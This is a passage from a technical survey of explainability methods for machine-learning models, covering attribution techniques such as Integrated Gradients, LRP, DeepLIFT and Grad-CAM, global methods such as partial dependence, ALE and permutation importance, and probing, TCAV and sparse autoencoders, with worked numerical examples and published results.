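The straight-line path from the baseline to the input is also a choice. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), then x₁ is always the smaller value along the line, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole score to x₁. Shapley values give each feature ½, because whichever is added second raises the score from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

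### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the class score as a fixed quantity, relevance, and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit distributes its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If unit i has activation aᵢ and is connected to unit j by weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and the basic rule is

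Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Suppose units 1 and 2, with activations 1 and 2, feed units P and Q, which hold relevance of 0.8 and 0.2.

| | Contribution to P | Contribution to Q | Relevance received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 | ¾ of 0.8 + ½ of 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Unit 2 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | ¼ of 0.8 + ½ of 0.2 = 0.3 |

The shares in the lower layer again add up to 1.0. Repeating the step down to the input gives every pixel or word a share of the score.

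The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If unit 2's weight to Q were −0.45, the contributions to Q would be 1 and −0.9, which sum to 0.1. Q's relevance of 0.2 would then split into 2 and −1.8. The ε-rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero by a small ε. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to 1 and −0.9, but they add up to only 0.1, so half of Q's relevance is lost.

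Another variant, the γ-rule, gives extra weight to positive contributions. People usually combine several rules, one for each group of layers. Stefani and colleagues report that no single rule is best and that choosing well takes detailed knowledge of the model. Two analysts who choose different rules can therefore get different maps from the same network. If the network uses only ReLU units (which output max(0, z)) and has no constant terms, applying the ε-rule everywhere with a very small ε gives the same result as gradient × input. Much of the difference between LRP and simpler methods thus comes from the choice of rules.

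### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) runs the network on the input and on a reference, then compares the activations. Its Rescale rule replaces each unit's derivative in backpropagation with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input.

In the saturation example, the ReLU's input, 1 − x, falls from 1 at the baseline to −1 at x = 2, and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the change in output to the change in input is (−1)/(−2) = ½, whereas the derivative at x = 2 is 0. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the overall multiplier is also ½. Multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same answer, but this method needs only a single backward pass.

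Sarpong and Commey say the two methods agree closely only under narrow conditions and can diverge in networks with attention or with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops at an intermediate layer instead of going back to the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Grad-CAM usually takes the maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer, averages the derivative of the class score s over the Z positions of each map, and uses the averages as weights:

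αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose two maps have weights 0.5 and −1. At a position where their activations are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. At another position, where the activations are 0 and 2, the sum is −2, which the formula replaces with 0. The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

Grad-CAM discards evidence against the class, and the grid size of the network's last layer limits the heatmap's detail. If that grid is 7 × 7, the heatmap has only 49 independent values, however sharp the photograph, so small regions of interest are easily lost. Averaging the derivatives can also misrepresent the prediction, and a variant called HiResCAM omits that step. Instead of using derivatives, Ablation-CAM switches off one feature map at a time and measures the drop in the score, which takes an extra forward pass for every map.

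### How much each method demands of the model

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) calls the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods "portability". Model-specific methods differ widely in what they require. Gradients and Integrated Gradients need only a function that is differentiable almost everywhere and not made of flat steps. This includes nearly all neural networks, whether they take images, text or audio, but excludes ordinary decision trees.

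LRP and DeepLIFT need a suitable rule for every kind of operation in the network. Mamba, a recent architecture for long sequences, multiplies pairs of signals. If LRP gives both factors the full relevance of their product, the total doubles at every multiplication. A version of LRP called MambaLRP treats one factor as a constant and sends all the relevance through the other.

Grad-CAM works on the narrowest range of models of these methods, because it needs feature maps laid out like the input. Vision transformers cut an image into patches, which can provide a similar grid, but the results tend to be worse. In a study of disease classification that Stefani and colleagues describe, experts found Grad-CAM maps from convolutional networks more coherent than those from transformers, even though transformers could classify more accurately.

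### Completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network, so Sundararajan and colleagues compared methods by properties that any good attribution should have.

*Completeness*, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, means that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). *Sensitivity* means that if the input and the baseline differ in just one feature and get different scores, that feature's attribution is not zero. Plain gradients fail sensitivity, as the saturation example shows. Completeness implies sensitivity, because when only one feature differs, the whole change in score must be attributed to that feature.

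*Implementation invariance* means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. The paper tests it on

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g compute the same function because their inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0. At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), both output 1. Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same values for f, but 2 and −1 for g. LRP also gives different attributions for the two networks. These differences arise because ratios of differences, unlike derivatives, don't obey the chain rule when a network is broken into steps.

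This is a drawback of DeepLIFT if the user wants to understand the function, since training could have produced either network by chance. Someone debugging one particular network might not mind an explanation that depends on where that network subtracts the 1.

Guided backpropagation does not satisfy even sensitivity. It modifies ordinary backpropagation by deleting negative signals at each ReLU, which produces crisp, attractive pictures. In the network f, raising x₂ can only lower the output, so the signal that reaches x₂ is negative and its attribution is always zero.

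| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | No | Yes |
| Gradient × input | Only for linear models | Not in general | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | No | No | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| LRP | Sums to f(x), apart from what ε and constant terms absorb | Depends on the rules | Not in general |
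| Grad-CAM | No | Not in general | Depends on the layer |

Readers can check LRP's entry for sensitivity on the saturation example. At x = 2 the ReLU outputs 0 and the whole score comes from the constant 1, so the basic rule gives x no relevance.

Integrated Gradients does best in this table, but its inventors chose the criteria. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) counts SHAP and SmoothGrad as implementation-invariant too. Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable features alike. Methods that average over several paths, such as Shapley values, can have the same properties.

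### Sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the methods experimentally in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that an explanation of what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Their first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. They also randomised single layers on their own. Their second test trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They used the large photograph classifier Inception v3 and small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

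When the model's weights were randomised, the maps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so these methods passed. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, barely changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no model.

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. With random weights in several blocks of Inception v3, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the absolute values of the attributions still ranked the pixels in a similar order. But the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input, and a picture of a bird multiplied by random numbers still looks like a bird. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and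 colleagues confirmed in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map, and found that conclusions drawn from images do not transfer directly to text.

Some of these verdicts may depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so it may be appropriate for both a random network and a trained one to respond to it. They designed tasks where the two should differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed. The evidence is mainly example maps judged by eye, which Adebayo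 and colleagues warned about, although here the researchers knew which object determined the label.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the weight-randomisation test to rank methods. In 1,000 photographs, they blurred the regions that each method scored highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified influential regions much better than gradients or Integrated Gradients did, although guided backpropagation does badly on the randomisation test.

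One problem is that the test gives noise a good score. The structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two maps are, depends on how much their pixels vary together. Maps of random noise don't vary together, so they get nearly the best possible score on the test even though they explain nothing.

The other is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, and a faithful map should stay blank there. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. The paper proves that if two groups have the same number of units and one group's activations are at least ten times as strong as the other's, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive total in at most about 3% of cases. Skip connections preserve even more of the original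 output.

Binder and several of his colleagues helped to invent LRP, one of the methods the test penalises, and they admit that blurring creates unnatural images too. Neither point undermines the argument about noise. They still accept that explanations should respond to the weights, and recommend the test as a yes-or-no check. A method fails if its maps never change, but a larger change doesn't necessarily mean a better method.

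Recent papers use the test more cautiously but differ on how to measure change. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder's criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls the test complementary. When its last three layers were randomised, SSIM was the only one of three measures to show a clear change in one LRP variant. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), two measures gave conflicting results for the same map. After full randomisation, its cosine similarity to the original was still 0.963, which suggests a clear failure, but the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce.

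### Attention weights

At each attention layer, a transformer updates the vector for a word or image patch using a weighted average of vectors computed from all the words or patches. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like attributions that the model has already computed.

A word's contribution to the class score depends on its vector as well as its attention weight, so the weight alone does not measure it. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.9 but its vector has no effect on the score, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector that would add 5 at full weight. The first word contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.5. Attention is also only one of the routes by which a word can affect the output. In recurrent networks with attention, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out, a word can also affect it through the network's memory.

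Critics of attention as explanation found that very different weights can give the same or nearly the same prediction. For example, if two words have identical vectors, moving weight from one to the other changes nothing. According to Sarpong and Commey, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can be one plausible explanation without being the only one. This seems right, since the weights are part of the calculation, but they still provide only a hypothesis about what mattered. That hypothesis needs testing, for instance by removing the words with the highest weights.

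Attention rollout tries to account for depth by averaging each layer's attention weight matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the skip connection, and multiplying the results across layers. It cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Newer methods multiply the attention weights' relevance by the gradient of the class score and keep only the positive part, so the map depends on the class. In a medical imaging comparison that Stefani and colleagues cite, one such method was more faithful than rollout and LIME.

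## Explanations of a whole model

One way to explain a whole model is to combine many local explanations, but other methods describe it directly.

### Partial dependence

To draw a partial dependence plot for age in a loan model, an analyst sets every applicant's age to 20 and averages the predictions, then does the same for 21, and so on. For feature j and value v,

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

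where xᵢ,₋ⱼ stands for the other features of example i, which keep their real values.

A partial dependence plot shows an average, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and x₂ is 1 for half of the examples and −1 for the rest. Raising x₁ then raises half of the predictions and lowers the other half by the same amount, so the plot is flat. Individual conditional expectation plots show both effects because they have a separate line for each example.

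Correlated features cause a problem that is harder to notice. In the spam filter example, half of all messages contain both words and half contain neither. The average score is 0.1 with A removed from every message and 0.7 with A added to every message, so A's effect is 0.6. For B, the averages are 0.3 and 0.5, so its effect is 0.2. If the filter scored a message with A alone at 0 instead of 0.5, every real message would keep its score, because none contains A alone. But A's effect would fall to 0.35 and B's would rise to 0.45, so B would rank above A.

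Dependence in real data is rarely that perfect, but flexible models can make strange predictions wherever they had no training data. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, fitted a regression tree to 200 points close to the line x₂ = x₁, with y = x₁ + x₂². At x₁ = 0.2, partial dependence averages the tree's predictions over all values of x₂, including high ones that never occur with such a low x₁. The predictions for those combinations were much too high, and so was the partial dependence curve.

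### Accumulated local effects

Averaging only over real examples with x₁ near 0.2 would avoid the impossible inputs, but it would combine the effects of the two features. Since x₂ rises with x₁, the curve would follow roughly x₁ + x₁² instead of x₁.

Apley's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), is to average differences between predictions. The analyst cuts the range of feature j into K intervals with edges z₀, z₁, …, z_K. For each example in interval k, the model makes two predictions, one with the feature at the interval's upper edge and one with it at the lower edge. The analyst averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from the left:

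ALEⱼ(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) ]

The outer sum runs up to the interval that contains v, and the inner sum runs over the nₖ examples in interval k. A constant then centres the curve on zero. In the example, moving x₁ from 0.2 to 0.3 changes the true value from 0.2 + x₂² to 0.3 + x₂². The x₂² terms cancel, leaving the correct difference of 0.1.

When Apley repeated the experiment with 50 neural networks, the ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were of little use. ALE also needs fewer predictions. It takes 2n however many intervals there are, whereas partial dependence takes K × n, or 25 times as many when K = 50.

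An ALE curve shows how a model's output responds to small changes in a feature, averaged over examples where those changes are plausible. When features are correlated and interact, the curve can differ from partial dependence even if the function is known exactly. For f = x₁x₂ with positively correlated, normally distributed features, the average slope is proportional to x₁, so the ALE curve is a parabola, but the partial dependence plot is flat. Apley considers the choice between them largely academic, because nobody should interpret single-feature curves on their own when the interaction is that strong.

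### Permutation importance

Neither curve shows how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature. Permutation importance measures this by shuffling one column of the data and recording how much the average loss L increases:

VIⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

Shuffling can also create impossible inputs. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The paper also simulates data from a formula with ten features, two of which have a correlation of 0.9. With random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked those two features above three others with the same coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. With linear models, which extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is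 linear, the ranking was correct.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found a far larger distortion in data on Boston house values. In a linear regression with interaction terms, shuffling a variable for residential zoning gave an importance of about 220. The variance of the house values is 84, so if the loss is squared error, the shuffled model was much worse than one that always predicts the average. When they shuffled only the part of the variable that the other features could not predict, its importance fell to 0.72. Another restricted method gave 54, so the result depends heavily on which restricted method is used. A random forest was much less affected, probably because it averages outcomes from its training data and so cannot predict values outside their range.

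Other remedies are to drop or shuffle the feature and then retrain. But these describe a new model and change what "important" means. If two features carry the same information, a retrained model can do without either, so both look unimportant. Restricted shuffling has a similar effect. In Borgonovo and colleagues' version of the ten-feature simulation, the correct importance of a correlated feature falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, although its coefficient stays at 1. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that restricted and unrestricted measures often give drastically different results when features are highly correlated. The restricted kind measures what a feature adds to the others, which may be very little even if the model relies on it heavily.

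### Surrogate trees and TREPAN

A global surrogate imitates the model on all inputs at once. An early example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used to turn small neural networks into decision trees. It works as follows:

1. Ask the network to label all the training examples, and put them in a single node.
2. Choose the node with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node with 10% reach and 50% fidelity (0.05) comes before one with 40% reach and 90% fidelity (0.04).
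3. If the node has fewer than 1,000 examples, invent more. Draw each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, keep to the conditions on the path to this node, and ask the network for the labels.
4. Find the yes/no test that best separates the labels. Then try adding conditions to it, which can produce tests such as "at least two of these three are true".
5. Query the network again for each new branch. If nearly all inputs there very probably get the same label, end the branch. Otherwise, add it to the nodes waiting for a split.
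6. Return to step 2 until no nodes are waiting or the tree has 15 splits.

Ordinary tree learning runs short of examples in the lower branches. Step 3 solves this because the network can label as many inputs as needed. TREPAN needs only these labels from the network, so it would work on other black boxes too, although Bodria and colleagues list it as model-specific.

The fidelity of a finished surrogate g is the share of test inputs on which it agrees with the black box f:

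fidelity(g) = (1/n) · (number of inputs xᵢ with g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ))

Accuracy, by contrast, compares predictions with the true labels. The table compares TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned trees directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
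| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The promoter figures show how far a good surrogate can depart from its model. The task has two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, one of them is right. They disagreed on 14.3% of the sequences, and the network was 3 points more accurate overall, so the tree was right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of all sequences. That is more than half of the 9.4% that the network misclassified, and the tree's rules cannot explain why the network misclassified sequences that the tree got right.

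A tree with perfect fidelity could still use tests that the network does not, just as the surrogate for rearrest used race when the model it described never did. Because step 3 draws features independently, some branches may also describe how the network behaves on inputs that never occur.

### Feature visualization

A developer with access to the weights can study the network's intermediate computations. One method, feature visualization, starts from a random image and repeatedly changes its pixels to increase the activation of a chosen unit. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) mentions an image of a dumbbell made this way that included an arm holding the dumbbell, which suggests that the network had learned to associate dumbbells with arms.

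This supports only the claim that the finished image activates the unit strongly. Ordinary images that activate the unit may look quite different, and a strong activation may not affect the final score.

### Probing classifiers

Probing tests whether a network's activations contain information about a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method, which leaves the original model unchanged. An analyst records the model's activations at one layer for many inputs, then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the property from them. If the probe works on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property.

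A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. A probe can find a good deal of usable information even in the activations of a randomly initialised network, and a powerful probe can memorise which words have which label. Hewitt and Liang therefore also train the same probe on random labels, which it can only memorise, and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels to get its selectivity. Suppose a complex probe scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, while a linear probe scores 95% and 70%. The linear probe is better evidence about the network because its selectivity is 25 points instead of 5.

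Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which every training example had the same value of a property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still recover it from the model's activations.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the language model BERT uses a property by removing that property from its activations. They repeatedly trained a linear probe and deleted the direction it relied on, then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. The accuracy of ordinary probes did not correlate with this drop in performance. In an earlier experiment that Belinkov cites, however, adjusting activations with the help of a probe made a language model better at matching verbs to their subjects. Some properties that probes find do affect the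 output, but identifying them requires intervening on the model.

### Concept activation vectors

TCAV combines a linear probe with the gradients of a class score. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", Kim and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Record the activations of both sets at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to its boundary, points towards the striped side and has length 1.
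4. For each zebra picture x, compute the gradient of the zebra score with respect to that layer's activations, and take its dot product with v. The result, S(x), is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise the score.
5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0.

For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and let four pictures have the gradients (2, 1), (1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Their dot products with v are 2.0, 0.2, −0.2 and 1.1. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/4. The score ignores size, so 0.2 counts as much as 2.0.

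Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed misleading results, such as a high score for "dotted" in zebras.

Kim et al. also tested TCAV on a task where they could check its answers. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different share of wrong captions for each network, then measured accuracy on pictures without captions to see how much each network relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched these results for cabs and cucumbers. When 50 people judged from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

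A high TCAV score means that the class score is sensitive to one direction in one layer. The direction depends on the example pictures. For instance, if most of the striped objects in them are outdoors, the direction may partly represent outdoor scenes.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and TCAV can only find properties that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list, which is why *Position* (2025) recommends the method for discovering unknown concepts. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector h as a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs h from that list. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the two steps, here with ReLU as the non-linear function:

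z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used this loss, and *Follow the Features* (2026) still presents it as a common choice.

A small example shows why the penalty leads to few active features. Let h = (2, 1), and let three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.89, 0.45), each of length 1. The first two can reconstruct h with values of 2 and 1, for a total of 3. The third points the same way as h and can reconstruct it alone with a value of 2.24, so using it gives a smaller penalty. The penalty also lowers the feature values. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the third feature is 2.14, which makes the reconstruction slightly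 too small.

Raising λ makes the features sparser but the reconstruction worse, and the explanation omits whatever the reconstruction misses. *RAVEL* (2024), which rewrote 4,096 activations of the language model Llama 2 as 16,384 features, warns that the method becomes less faithful to the model as the reconstruction error grows.

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. A good label shows what the feature correlates with but, like a successful probe, does not show that the feature affects the output.

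### Testing features by intervention

Recent work tests this by changing features while the model runs. Ablation sets a feature to zero, and steering adds a multiple of its direction to the activations. Changing a useful feature should mainly affect the intended output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the drop in the intended output by the average change in the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means the ablation affected the intended output about as much as it affected the others on average.

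Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour may not be the ones that influence it. In an example they picked afterwards to illustrate this, Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

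The average of Δ · ∇F estimates how a change Δ to the activations affects the output F, and computing it takes one backward pass per prompt. Across four pairs of language models and autoencoders, this estimate correctly predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91–97% of the cases where the ablation had an effect. Linear probes were right in only 17–35%, which is worse than guessing. One likely reason is that the probes read only the last word position, so they predict no effect for a feature that is active only earlier in the prompt.

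In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attributions for features of GPT-2 Small on the sentiment of film reviews. In a small neural probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlation with the size of steering effects was at most 0.28, and their correlation with the direction was close to zero or slightly negative. Some of the mismatch may come from the probe rather than the attribution methods, because the attributions explained a probe trained on the features, while the steering tests measured GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The weights of a linear probe correlated more strongly with direction, at 0.41. That contrasts with Guo and colleagues' result, but the two experiments used different tasks and interventions.

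Interventions have weaknesses too. *Many Are My Names* (2026) notes that ablation can miss a feature's role if other features carry the same information, much as occlusion misses redundant words. It therefore prefers steering in both directions, but acknowledges that this pushes the model outside its normal range of activations. A steering effect may be real without ever occurring in ordinary use. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) therefore examines whether the same intervention has similarly structured effects across many contexts.

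Steering can also have side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites work in which steering improved the intended safety behaviour but worsened unrelated abilities. The paper investigates whether simple statistics, such as how often a feature is active together with others, can predict such damage before anyone intervenes.

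## What is gained and lost between local and global explanations

A local explanation can be accurate near one input and badly wrong elsewhere, while a global one covers every input only by averaging or simplifying. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ illustrates both problems. Near the point (1, 1), its best linear approximation is x₁ + x₂ − 1. This gives 0.8 at (0.9, 0.9), where the true value is 0.81, but −3 at (−1, −1), where the true value is 1. The direction of a feature's effect can change over a much shorter distance. Raising x₁ raises the output at (1, 0.1) but lowers it at (1, −0.1).

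Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features that matter across a whole model may not matter for one case, and vice versa. They add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true only if "global fidelity" means that the explanation matches the model at every input. In practice people measure it as an average, which can hide errors on individual inputs.

### A product of two variables

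Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each equally likely to be −1 or +1. Flipping x₁ always changes the output by 2, but the partial dependence plot for x₁ is flat at zero because the positive and negative changes cancel on average.

The average output is 0 when neither feature is known, and still 0 when only one is known, because the other can have either sign. When both are known, the output is x₁x₂. So x₁ adds nothing if it enters first and x₁x₂ if it enters second, and its Shapley value is the average of the two, x₁x₂/2. By symmetry, x₂ has the same value.

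| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Shapley value of x₁ | Partial dependence on x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |

The Shapley value of x₁ is never zero, but its signed average over the four points is 0. Its absolute average is 0.5.

The local values are also easy to misread. At (−1, −1), x₁ has a Shapley value of +0.5, yet raising x₁ to 1 would lower the output from 1 to −1. The positive sign means that x₁ = −1 gives a higher output here than averaging over both values of x₁ would. People need several rows of the table to recognise that the function is a product, so what they learn depends a good deal on how they combine the rows.

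### Choosing representative cases

The most direct way to get from local to global is to show people several local explanations. SP-LIME (submodular pick), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced along with LIME, chooses which ones:

1. Explain every example in a dataset with LIME. Put the absolute weights in a table W, with a row for each example and a column for each feature.
2. Give each feature j an importance Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|).
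3. Define the coverage of a set of examples as the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of their explanations.
4. Starting with no examples, keep adding the one that raises coverage most, up to the number B that the user is willing to read.

Suppose "Posting", "Host" and "God" have importances of 3, 2 and 1. The explanations for two posts use "Posting" and "Host", and the explanation for a third uses only "God". The procedure first picks one of the first two posts, for a coverage of 5. The other would add nothing, so it picks the third post next. Finding the best set is intractable in general, but this step-by-step choice always reaches at least 63% of the best coverage.

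Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on two versions of their classifier for posts about Christianity and atheism. The original was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of newly collected web pages. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 88.6% and 69.0%, so the worse model had the higher accuracy on the ordinary test. The researchers showed explanations from both to online workers, 100 in each condition, and asked which model would do better in the real world. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, reports that 75% chose correctly when the examples were random. Considerably more chose correctly when SP-LIME selected the examples.

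In another experiment, researchers trained a classifier on 20 photographs chosen to make it tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Twelve mentioned snow as a possible cue before they saw LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards. The number who trusted the model fell from ten to three. People can evidently infer a general rule from a few local explanations, at least when the rule is this simple.

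SP-LIME needs a LIME explanation for every example before it can choose any. With 2,000 documents and 5,000 samples each, this takes ten million queries. It then discards all the explanations it doesn't show, and with them any indication of how common each pattern is. It also ignores the signs of the scores when choosing, so if the four explanations of the product went into step 4, any one of them would cover both features and the other three would add no coverage. A user who read only one would see two positive scores or two negative ones, depending on how the software broke the tie.

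### Averaging Shapley values

Another common approach is to compute Shapley values for many examples and average their absolute values:

Iⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|

The absolute value is necessary because every feature's signed average is zero in any model if the features are independent and the examples come from the same distribution as the baseline. Under these conditions, the average of v(S) over all examples equals the model's average output for every S, so adding a feature to S doesn't change the average.

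Absolute averages detect that x₁ matters in the product, which partial dependence misses. But the additive function (x₁ + x₂)/2 has the same absolute averages, 0.5 for each feature, even though raising x₁ always raises its output. The average discards an effect's direction, its dependence on other features, and its distribution across cases. For example, a feature that contributes 5 in 1% of cases and nothing otherwise gets the same score, 0.05, as one that contributes 0.05 every time.

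Many analysts therefore plot every value as a dot, coloured by the feature's value. For x₁ in the product, the dots would form two groups, at −0.5 and +0.5, with both colours in each. A reader could tell that the effect of x₁ depends on something else, but not that it depends on x₂.

Averaging works even less well for images, because the same pixel shows different things in different pictures. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average of its heatmaps highlights the centre of the image.

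### Clustering relevance maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues' own method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), sorts heatmaps into groups instead of averaging them. It has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP relevance map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering, which finds clusters from the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities.
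4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated clusters, and have a person inspect those clusters.

SpRAy was applied to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique than deep networks, and recognised horses very well. SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it lay on a source tag, a copyright mark in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Removing the tag greatly weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

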